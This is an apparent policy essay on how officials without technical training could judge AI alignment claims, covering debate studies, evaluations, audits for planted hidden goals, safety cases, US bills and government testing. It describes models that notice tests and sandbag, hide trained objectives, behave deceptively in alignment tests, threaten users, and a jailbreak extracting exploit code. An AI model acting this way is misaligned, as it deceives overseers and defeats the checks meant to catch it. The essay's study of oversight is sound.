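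The survey tested whether judges could explain the criteria, but someone may recognise a bad study without being able to define falsifiability. Kovera and McAuliff (2000), in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, tested judgement more directly. Each judge read a description of a psychologist's study that was either sound or had one of three flaws: it lacked a control group, it could not separate the effect of interest from another cause (a confound), or the experimenter's expectations could have influenced the results. The descriptions also varied in whether a peer-reviewed journal had published the work.

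Only 17% of the judges said they would admit the evidence, and neither the quality of the study nor peer review affected that rate. The judges were strict, but they rejected good research as often as bad. A regulator who assessed alignment schemes this way would approve few of them, but the share of unsound schemes would be the same among her approvals as among the applications. If 95% of the schemes submitted were unsound, 95% of those she approved would be unsound too.

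Scientific training helped somewhat. Trained judges rated the sound study higher than untrained judges did, and the study with the confound lower. But they were no better at judging the studies with a missing control group or possible experimenter bias. Their failure with the missing control group is more worrying, because control groups are a basic part of scientific method, and a study without one can't show what would have happened anyway.

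Both studies are about 25 years old, and judges in a real hearing would have lawyers and rival experts to point out the flaws. Still, the problem seems to have persisted: *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, a more recent overview, lists reasons why courts sometimes fail to keep bad science out. Judges also have an easier task than an alignment regulator would. The flaws in Kovera and McAuliff's descriptions were textbook errors that any psychologist could have explained, so the judges lacked only the expertise to spot them.

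### Whether hearing both sides helps

Courts hope that rival experts will expose each other's mistakes, and AI researchers hope that AI models will do the same in debates. In their experiments, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a less knowledgeable judge decides which is right. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

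Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. The debaters argued for three rounds, and a tool marked each of their quotations that matched the story. Human judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, compared with 78% for those who questioned a single adviser and 88% for those who read a debate.

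When Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate, because the debaters improved more at defending the right answer than the wrong one. Making a single adviser more persuasive had the opposite effect. This suggests that a regulator should worry about meeting a persuasive applicant when nobody is there to argue the other side.

These judges knew nothing about the stories beforehand, whereas officials usually already have opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, and the sceptics gained as much as the others. A single adviser lowered accuracy among people with mainstream views from 63.4% to 55.9%.

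Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a harder test with 507 people. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life), and arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued over a more specific claim. Debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still only 7.6 percentage points above what random guessing would achieve. A single adviser produced no improvement.

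In Carro and colleagues' study, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when groups voted after the debate and gave more weight to their confident members. Participants who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right about 74% of the time. Letting people discuss the question after the debate added nothing. A licensing board might therefore do better if its members voted before they talked.

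An official who wants to leave the decision to an AI judge should be more cautious. In the same experiments, debate made GPT-5.2 more accurate but appeared to make Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that the weakest AI judges did 6.3% better when the advisers worked through their disagreement step by step than when they debated, while stronger judges did slightly worse. A weak judge may find an agreed answer easier to check than two sophisticated arguments. But an official would have little need to choose between real experts who could be relied on to reach agreement this way.

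*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) helps explain why the results vary so much. One model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged. Debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. When these conditions weren't met, judges did much less checking once they had seen a critique. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

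A government could apply this cheaply by paying a competent outsider to criticise each application and requiring the official to check the main criticisms herself. That would catch many of the mistakes the field already knows how to recognise. In all these experiments, though, the researchers knew which answer was right, and one of the debaters was usually defending it. In a dispute over how to align superhuman AI, both sides may be wrong. The debaters in the Khan study could also quote from a story that contained the answer, and alignment researchers have no such text.

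### Three meanings of "alignment"

Experts sometimes appear to disagree because they are answering different questions. Jha and colleagues describe three things that researchers mean when they call a system aligned:

- **Task reliability:** the system does what its users or developers want it to do.
- **Social judiciousness:** the system, in the setting where people use it, doesn't create or worsen harmful trends in society.
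- **Takeover avoidance:** the system doesn't work towards undesirable outcomes in the world, such as taking control away from people.

The usual definition of alignment, that a system pursues what its designers or users intend, is closest to task reliability. A system that secretly planned to seize power would also fail to meet this definition, but one that carried out a harmful intention would meet it. For example, a company may want its recommendation system to get as many clicks as possible, and the system may do this reliably but harm society by making people addicted.

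Progress on one meaning of alignment can make another harder to achieve. Reducing hallucination, where a language model invents facts, makes the model more reliable and less likely to spread misinformation. But a model with a more accurate picture of the world may also understand its own situation better. If it had aims that its developers didn't share, it might be better at noticing when they were testing it and at underperforming on purpose. Jha and colleagues treat the size of this effect as an open question for experiments. They also describe a case in which researchers penalise a model for reasoning that looks bad, which improves the visible reasoning but may teach the model to hide its intentions.

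An official who asks three experts whether a model is aligned may therefore get three different answers, all honest and correct. Laws can cause the same confusion. Jha and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act refers to alignment with human intent and calls for appropriate methods of evaluation, but does not distinguish between the three meanings. An auditor who checks for racial bias needs different methods from one who checks whether a model can copy itself onto other computers. The official can clear up much of this confusion by asking what the developer is aligning, and to what.

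Jha and colleagues accept that the three aims don't always conflict, since some work, such as removing harmful material from the training data, serves more than one of them. They don't accept that such cases are the rule, and they note that even outside testing, which almost everyone supports, may test for the wrong danger.

Some disagreements remain even when the terms are clear. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who give it low priority mostly do so because they think it is unlikely, which is a dispute about facts. Jha and colleagues cite a citation analysis by Roytburg and Miller, who found that researchers in AI ethics and AI safety each tend to cite their own community. An official who wanted to judge a view by how much expert support it has would first have to decide which community's experts to count.

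Researchers who fear a takeover, such as Soares, Hubinger and Carlsmith, disagree about how hard it will be to prevent. These three have read much of the same evidence, so an official who learned what they know would still not know which of them is right.

Alignment researchers' predictions of how a superhuman system will behave may not be worth much. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues that experts making judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be right than novices, and are open to much the same biases. This claim would be absurd for astronomers predicting eclipses, who find out when they are wrong and correct their methods. It is much more plausible for alignment researchers, because they have never had a superhuman system to test their predictions against.

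An official can still learn something from a disagreement she can't settle. If many informed people with different interests think a scheme might fail, she knows the company has not proved its case. That is reason enough to refuse if, like Frances Kelsey, she has the legal power to wait. She would need to decide how many objectors justify a refusal, because a few qualified people object to almost everything, including vaccines. If she set the number low enough to be safe, she might never approve anything.

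### Vannevar Bush and the atomic bomb

During the Second World War, Vannevar Bush had to deal with a question that science had not yet settled. In October 1939 President Roosevelt received a letter, signed by Albert Einstein and written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning that a chain reaction in uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs. The American government did little about it for the next two years. Bush, an engineer and inventor who had been vice president of MIT, ran the government's wartime research and was responsible for the uranium work from June 1940.

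Vannevar Bush understood technology far better than most officials, but he had good reason to hesitate. The physicists who told him an atomic bomb was possible also wanted him to fund their research. They might have been right about the physics but wrong about whether anyone could build one in time for the war. Nuclear fission was so new that he had hardly any independent experts to ask.

In 1941 Vannevar Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the possible military uses of nuclear fission, and it produced three reports between May and November. Bush insisted on adding engineers to the review to get practical estimates. Arthur Compton, the physicist who led it, later recalled that the engineers refused to estimate how long a bomb would take or what it would cost, because they didn't have enough data. Compton then suggested three to five years and some hundreds of millions of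 dollars, and nobody objected. He was right about the time, but the project cost about two billion dollars. Richard Rhodes quotes Compton's account in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*.

The engineers were real experts, and they had all the relevant information that existed. More engineers could not have produced the missing data. The committee still had to recommend something, so it adopted one man's guess, and a reader of the final report might easily have mistaken the figure for a panel's considered view.

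Experiments did more to reduce the uncertainty. The government's first grant for uranium research, $6,000, helped pay for graphite so that Enrico Fermi and his colleagues could measure how many neutrons it absorbed. If it had absorbed too many, their reactor design would have failed. It absorbed few enough for them to continue, and in Chicago in December 1942 they produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction. After that, nobody had to rely on physicists' judgment that a chain reaction was possible.

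The government had committed itself to the bomb before the Chicago experiment. By the summer of 1941, a British committee had concluded from theoretical calculations and laboratory work at several universities that a uranium bomb was feasible. Bush took its findings to Roosevelt in October, before the last American review was complete and while important questions were still open. Because the British scientists had done their own calculations and experiments, their agreement with the American physicists was the kind Goldman thinks a novice should count as evidence.

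An official who can't choose between alignment researchers could follow Bush's example by asking which inexpensive experiment would change one side's mind, and then paying for it. A researcher who can't name such an experiment is asking her to take his word. But alignment researchers can't be sure that strong models will behave like the weak ones they test, whereas Fermi could count on neutrons behaving the same way in a large pile of graphite as in a small one.

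## Tests, audits and safety cases as a substitute for judging the idea

If an official could judge alignment schemes by their results, as drug regulators judge medicines, she would not need to understand the argument behind each scheme. She would have the resulting models tested and reject any that failed.

A policymaker could draw on evaluations and on alignment audits, in which investigators search a model for aims its developer did not intend. A safety case would then combine the results.

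### What an evaluation can settle

Developers run most evaluations themselves, though some let outside firms or government testers examine a model before its release. An official without technical training can check much of this work. She can ask whether the testers used the version customers will get, whether they decided beforehand what would count as a failure, and whether the company reported every run or only the favorable ones.

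Bad results are usually easier to interpret than good ones. If a model breaks into a well-defended test network, the official knows it can do so, even if she doesn't know how. If it fails, the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time, or the model may have underperformed on purpose. Only someone skilled at drawing out a model's abilities can judge how strongly the failure suggests that the model can't break in.

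Passing every test also rules out less than it seems to. If a model misbehaves on a fraction *p* of tasks, its chance of passing *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves on fewer than about three tasks in 10,000. If customers gave it ten million tasks a day, it could still misbehave about 3,000 times a day. A company could tolerate that much rudeness, but not that many attempts to escape its control. The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use, but nobody can safely include situations in which a model would have a real chance to seize power.

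Some safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is in general. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a study that found this to be true of many benchmarks meant to measure whether AI systems are harmless. A company could therefore report rising safety scores simply because it kept building more capable models.

Test results can also mislead when testers don't compare a model with other sources of information. In a 2023 exercise at MIT, students without scientific training spent an hour getting alarming advice about pandemics from chatbots. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, found that Wikipedia had substantially similar information. Today's models are far more capable, so that finding doesn't show how dangerous they are. But an official should still ask what people could have done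 without the model, and she would need a biologist to assess the answer.

### Models that notice the test

In early 2026 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It found no glaring misalignment, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and gave no formal assessment.

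A model that recognises a test may still behave the same way outside it. Researchers can check this by interfering with the model's ability to recognise tests. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal signals that Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to use to recognise tests, and it misbehaved more often in some of them. Newer models have since replaced Sonnet 4.5, but the experiment suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test.

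Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks. If it can't recognise tests, it has about one chance in 23,000 of passing 1,000 of them without a failure. But if it recognises 95% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, it will misbehave in only about 0.05% of all tests. It then has a 61% chance of a spotless record, which an official couldn't tell apart from a safe model's.

Testers can make their tests more realistic, for example by basing them on records of actual use, and they can look inside the network for signs that the model recognizes a test. The official can ask how often the model appeared to notice a test and how it behaved when it didn't. However, a low figure might mean either that the model rarely notices tests or that it has stopped mentioning them. An expert would have to judge which is more likely, and at present might not be able to.

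### Searching for a planted goal

Auditors have more freedom than ordinary testers. They can follow up odd answers, search the training data and look inside the network. But their skill is hard to measure, because with a normal model nobody knows whether there was a problem to find.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, avoided this problem by deliberately giving a language model a hidden objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model often scores the answers in place of human judges. The researchers invented 52 flaws in these scoring models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a language model on documents that described the flaws, then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that it had seen only in the documents. It had apparently learned a general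 aim of getting high scores from the scoring model, whatever the user wanted, and it concealed this aim when people asked.

Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three of the teams could examine the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, as a customer would, and did not find the objective.

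The result is encouraging, and it gives legislators a reason to guarantee auditors access to more than the finished product. But the teams knew there was something to find, and the training data contained documents describing the flaws that the model exploited. There would be no such documents if the model's aim had arisen by accident.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) repeated the idea on a larger scale. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secretly favouring a particular country or opposing AI regulation. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then audited the models, and the researchers varied which tools it could use.

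Several tools that worked well on their own did not help the agent much when it had to decide how to use them. Tools for reading the network sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools for asking the model many varied questions. How the researchers had planted a behaviour also made a large difference. Behaviours learned from documents were easier to find than those learned from examples of the behaviour, and training the model more thoroughly not to confess made behaviours even harder to find.

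Experiments like these could solve part of Goldman's problem of how a novice can recognise an expert. An official could commission a set of models, some with planted goals and some without, and send them to every firm that wants to be an auditor. She could then count how many planted goals each firm found and how many it reported that did not exist. She would not need to understand the firms' methods, and a firm's persuasiveness would not affect its score.

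She would still have to decide how far the score applies to a real model. *AuditBench* shows that an auditor's success varies with how a goal got into the model. Nobody knows which of the planted goals, if any, resembles a goal that might arise by accident in a much stronger system.

### A short safety case and its weakest step

Engineers have long used safety cases in industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil. The company argues in writing that its system is safe, and the regulator decides whether the argument holds. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several ways to make this argument for AI. A developer might show that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it would not try even if it could.

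The easiest safety argument for an official to check is that a model is too weak to do serious harm, since this depends mainly on evaluations of a model that already exists. Once models are strong enough to do such harm, the developer must instead argue that its safeguards would prevent it or that the model can be trusted not to cause it.

Suppose Larkfield has trained its successor model and wants to put it to work on alignment research inside the company. Its safety case might run as follows:

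1. In 20,000 test tasks, the successor never tried to deceive anyone or escape supervision.
2. A tool for finding hidden goals detected 90% of those that researchers had planted in the previous model.
3. The tool found no hidden goal in the successor, so the successor very probably has none.
4. If it misbehaves anyway, copies of the previous model will be watching and will alert the staff.
5. Larkfield can therefore safely let the successor do research.

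An official can check the first two statements against the company's records, or pay someone to repeat the tests. The weakest inference is in the third, where Larkfield assumes that a tool that found planted goals in one model would find an accidental goal in a more capable one.

Suppose that before the search there was a 10% chance that the successor had a hidden goal, and that the tool never raises false alarms. If the tool detects 90% of such goals, a clean result reduces the chance to about 1%. If it detects only 30%, the chance is still about 7%. Larkfield has measured the 90% rate on planted goals, but the safety case depends on the rate for accidental ones, which no one can measure without a collection of models known to have them.

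The fourth statement is supposed to protect the company if the third is wrong. It may not help much if Larkfield trained the previous model the same way, because the watchers could share the successor's faults or miss the same things as the staff. An expert could suggest ways to improve the evidence, such as planting goals in copies of the successor and asking outsiders to find them. The official would still depend on someone's judgement about goals that nobody planted.

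Safety cases can also fail for much simpler reasons. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry, found that the safety case had left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Many of those involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. An independent adviser signed off the work without reading the reports.

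A careful official with no engineering training might have stopped that safety case, because she could count the open hazards without understanding aircraft fuel systems. She could catch the same kind of carelessness in Larkfield's. But if Larkfield had been thorough and had recorded its reliance on the search tool as an accepted assumption, she would need more than care to tell whether the assumption was true.

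### A test that stopped a release

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, cited the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

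The model behaved badly in tests while people were watching, so the company held it back without needing a theory of the model's mind. The tests changed a decision worth a great deal of money, which should count against the view that alignment tests are only for show.

OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision. It could have set a lower standard, or released the model anyway. A rule against releasing any model that fails the company's own alignment tests could have produced the same result without requiring a regulator to judge any scheme, but it would reward companies for setting easy tests.

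Her next decision, on the later model GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, would have been harder. When a company returns with a model that passes, it may have removed the cause of the bad behaviour, or it may have trained the model until the behaviour no longer appeared in the tests. The scores could look the same in both cases, so a regulator would want to know what the company had changed and to have some tests the company had never seen.

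### Regulating how companies work

If officials can't yet interpret the evidence well, they might start by making companies produce more of it. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring manufacturers to print nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation.

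They argue that a lack of scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive rules but is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because process rules help people find out what the risks are. They list 15 measures. For example, a government could require developers to register their models, pay for independent risk assessments, report incidents and record how they would shut a system down. If the rules cover too many companies, some will do unnecessary paperwork, which is a small harm compared with a catastrophe.

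A legal duty to keep records would also change what companies choose to investigate. Lawyers commonly advise them not to write down dangers, since an opponent could use the documents in court. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Casper and colleagues want courts to be able to compare a developer's records with those of its competitors, so that failing to investigate would make a company look worse.

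In their terms, a merits review that can end in refusal and a ban on large training runs are both substantive, so their argument doesn't favour one over the other. They do say that until government agencies can evaluate AI risks well, the cost of a system or the computation used to train it "may be the only tenable proxy available" for deciding which systems a rule should cover.

Under process rules, Larkfield could register its model, file its safety case, report every incident and still put the successor to work. Casper and colleagues accept that somebody would have to act on the information, but they think a democratic society is better off having it. That is a good argument for process rules if the early failures are small enough to learn from. It is weaker for a system whose first serious failure might be irreversible. They point out that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful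 missions before the one that destroyed it.

Guha and colleagues are more doubtful that governments could run even the milder schemes. For each proposal, they ask whether the necessary technology exists and whether an agency could enforce it. Disclosure rules, which Casper and colleagues regard as cheap, work only if the agency has the expertise to know what to ask for and whether the answers are true.

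Licensing is harder, partly because a general-purpose model might write poems or run a laboratory, and it is difficult to write one safety standard for both. The agency would also have to supervise companies after licensing them, and the expense of a licence might protect the largest firms from competition. Guha and colleagues consider audits effective but expensive. Auditors would need uniform criteria simple enough to apply, and would have to stay independent of the companies they examine.

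Guha and colleagues were writing about many harms, including bias and loss of privacy. Some of their objections matter less if a law covers only a few developers and the worst dangers, because regulators can set a standard for preventing mass casualties without deciding what counts as a fair hiring decision. But the lack of agreed criteria was still a problem in 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a federal framework that OpenAI had proposed, and found that the framework's severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits depended on methods that do not yet exist.

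Advocacy groups still want audits. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations called for mandatory independent audits and government safety standards. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the White House has given the leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The auditors may therefore start work before anyone has agreed what they should check.

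### What three bills would ask officials to decide

In early December 2026, Congress was considering three serious bills on advanced AI. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but Hashim and colleagues say the bills differ greatly in what officials would have to judge.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the first version of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July, with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, among the sponsors. Under that version, no official ordinarily decides whether a company may train or release a model. The largest developers must hire a private assessor, called an independent verification organisation, to examine their safety practices continuously and report at least every six months. Other large developers need only an annual audit of whether they have followed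 their own published safety framework.

An auditor checking compliance can mostly compare what the company promised with what it did. The verification organisation has the much harder task of deciding whether the company has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The text defines this as enough mitigation for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than a billion dollars of damage.

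Suppose a model's benefits were worth $200 billion and the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The model would pass only if the chance of catastrophe were below 2%. If one group of experts put the chance at 0.1% and another at 20%, the assessor would have to decide which group to believe before applying the test.

The official would face the same difficulty one step earlier, when licensing the verification organisations. An Under Secretary of Commerce would grant the licences, and could do so only after finding that every element of an applicant's plan, including its benchmarks and methods, was adequate to ensure that the models it assessed reached the acceptable level. The Under Secretary would therefore have to judge whether a private firm's way of judging Larkfield's scheme was good enough, rather than judge the scheme itself. The text allows panels of experts to advise on this. It also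 requires the Under Secretary to withdraw a licence if new technology makes the firm's methods obsolete, so someone would have to notice when that happened.

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out a second decision, which is whether to suspend work on a model, including its use inside the company. The Commerce Secretary could do this after finding in writing that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary would have to justify the order if the company challenged it. This power suits a case where a model has just attacked a computer network, but it would be much harder to use against Larkfield, whose model has done nothing wrong and whose safety case merely contains a doubtful inference.

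*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the July text for giving the Under Secretary's office no founding provisions. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. The new version would leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

Adam Schiff introduced the **MONITOR Act** in the Senate on 3 December. It would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would do the testing. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff had described himself as "far from an expert" and called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas.

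This is the closest of the three to a merits review. An official would have to approve or reject each model, whereas the July FRONTIER text would let most releases go ahead without a decision. She could rely on the verification organisation's report, but if the report rested on an inference like Larkfield's third statement, she would be accepting that inference by approving the model. She could, however, refuse because a company had failed to prove its case, much as Kelsey did with thalidomide, without having to show that disaster was imminent. Approval before release may come late for a model whose most dangerous work is research inside the company.

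Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, then a discussion draft. Maloy said that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before staff or customers used them. Officials would write the safety standards that models had to meet, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft therefore leaves more of the judgement to the government's own staff than either of its rivals does. Government staff would have to decide what to test, what score to require and how much weight to give a pass.

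If developers were liable for unintended actions that their models took against other people, a court could look at the harm after it happened and would not have to predict whether an alignment scheme would work. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it can't compensate anyone for a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or leaves no court to hear the case.

The draft would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them. The centre could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research and development. An inspector could enforce such a ban on Larkfield by checking whether people or AI systems were doing the research, without deciding whether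 Larkfield's tool for finding hidden goals worked.

Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to come into force, but the Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost from the start. Until the other measures took effect, the Secretary might have to decide whether to use that power without the tests they were supposed to provide.

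## How much technical expertise governments have and how it is used

A Commerce Secretary who had to decide whether to halt a model would rely on staff for technical advice. The advice would be useful only if the staff understood the science and could examine the model, and if the Secretary listened to them.

A government can have technical expertise, access to companies' models, or a way for experts to influence decisions without having the other two. A professor who advises a minister may understand alignment well but never see a company's newest model. A government tester may spend a month with the model and find something worrying, but not be consulted before the minister lets the company release it.

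### The American testing centre

CAISSI, whose full name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is small for the job. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November 2026. If each employee cost $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Leading AI companies can offer senior researchers far more than $250,000 a year.

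The centre also has no permanent leader. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. At OpenAI he had led research on whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, a problem close to aligning AI that is more capable than people. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department changed its mind while he was still joining. The Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), reported that he started on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday, partly because he had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was feuding. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Since then the head of the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards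 and Technology (NIST), has also been the centre's acting director.

CAISSI has had better access to models than its budget might suggest. By June 2026, Anthropic had worked with the US government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and CAISSI's researchers have tested the safeguards on Anthropic's strongest public model. But this access depends on agreements with the companies, and a company that disliked the results could end its agreement.

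The centre's influence is harder to measure, but it seems to have shrunk. In June, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials about reports that the government had told the centre to stop publishing its test results. He pointed out that it had published serious security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped American businesses avoid them. He asked the White House to let the centre work with the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreaking and cybersecurity agency, and to publish what it could. In November the centre was still not publishing.

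By then the White House had also asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press anonymously. Critics fear that the White House will politicise the centre's decisions, and that staff will soften or withhold findings that the AI industry dislikes. Others argue that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

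Both could happen. Testers who brief the White House directly may have more influence than testers who publish reports that officials don't read. But if the centre publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether the White House is following its advice, ignoring it, or telling it what to conclude. A larger budget would support the hopeful reading, but the critics' concerns would remain largely unanswered unless the centre resumed publishing unwelcome results.

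President Trump's main group on AI is the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Clayton and Vance trained as lawyers, and Bessent ran a hedge fund. They have a lot of influence but would depend on others for scientific expertise.

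### The June 2026 order on access before release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The administration considered reviewing such models before release. One suggestion was to make developers prove them safe first, "just like an FDA drug". By that evening Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had backed away from the idea and said the government would empower "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy", according to AEI's *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn’t Ready*.

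President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), attributes this to concerns reportedly raised by David Sacks, his former AI adviser. The law firm Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, attributes the delay to worries about American competitiveness. The draft would have given the government 90 days to review a model, while the version Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30. Neither number has a known technical basis, such as an estimate of how long testers need to find out what a model can do.

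The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives technical staff some work. It directs several agencies to develop secret tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The NSA's director then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this scheme to create a licensing requirement.

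The NSA is a sensible choice for testing hacking ability, since few organisations know more about hacking. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST's director, only has to be consulted on the design of the process. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that deceived its developers but was poor at hacking might never count as covered. The order also does not require anyone to judge a company's alignment scheme.

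The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. The government would still make the final decision. An extra assessor would take up part of a short 30-day window, but the government could then use secret tests without leaving one agency to check its own work.

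The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. Outside experts can't judge whether a threshold is too high or too low without knowing what it is. The government has a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train models to pass them, but that reason doesn't apply to the rules about who decides and on what grounds.

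### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a much stronger power to restrict two versions of an Anthropic model. The company had released both on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that no foreign national could use either version without a licence. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities immediately, so it switched both off for everyone.

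The order came after researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reported a jailbreak (a way to get round a model's safeguards). Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had taken concerns to the White House.

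Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but a government tester with the Amazon report could have repeated the comparison quickly, because it only requires giving several models the same task, not a theory of AI minds.

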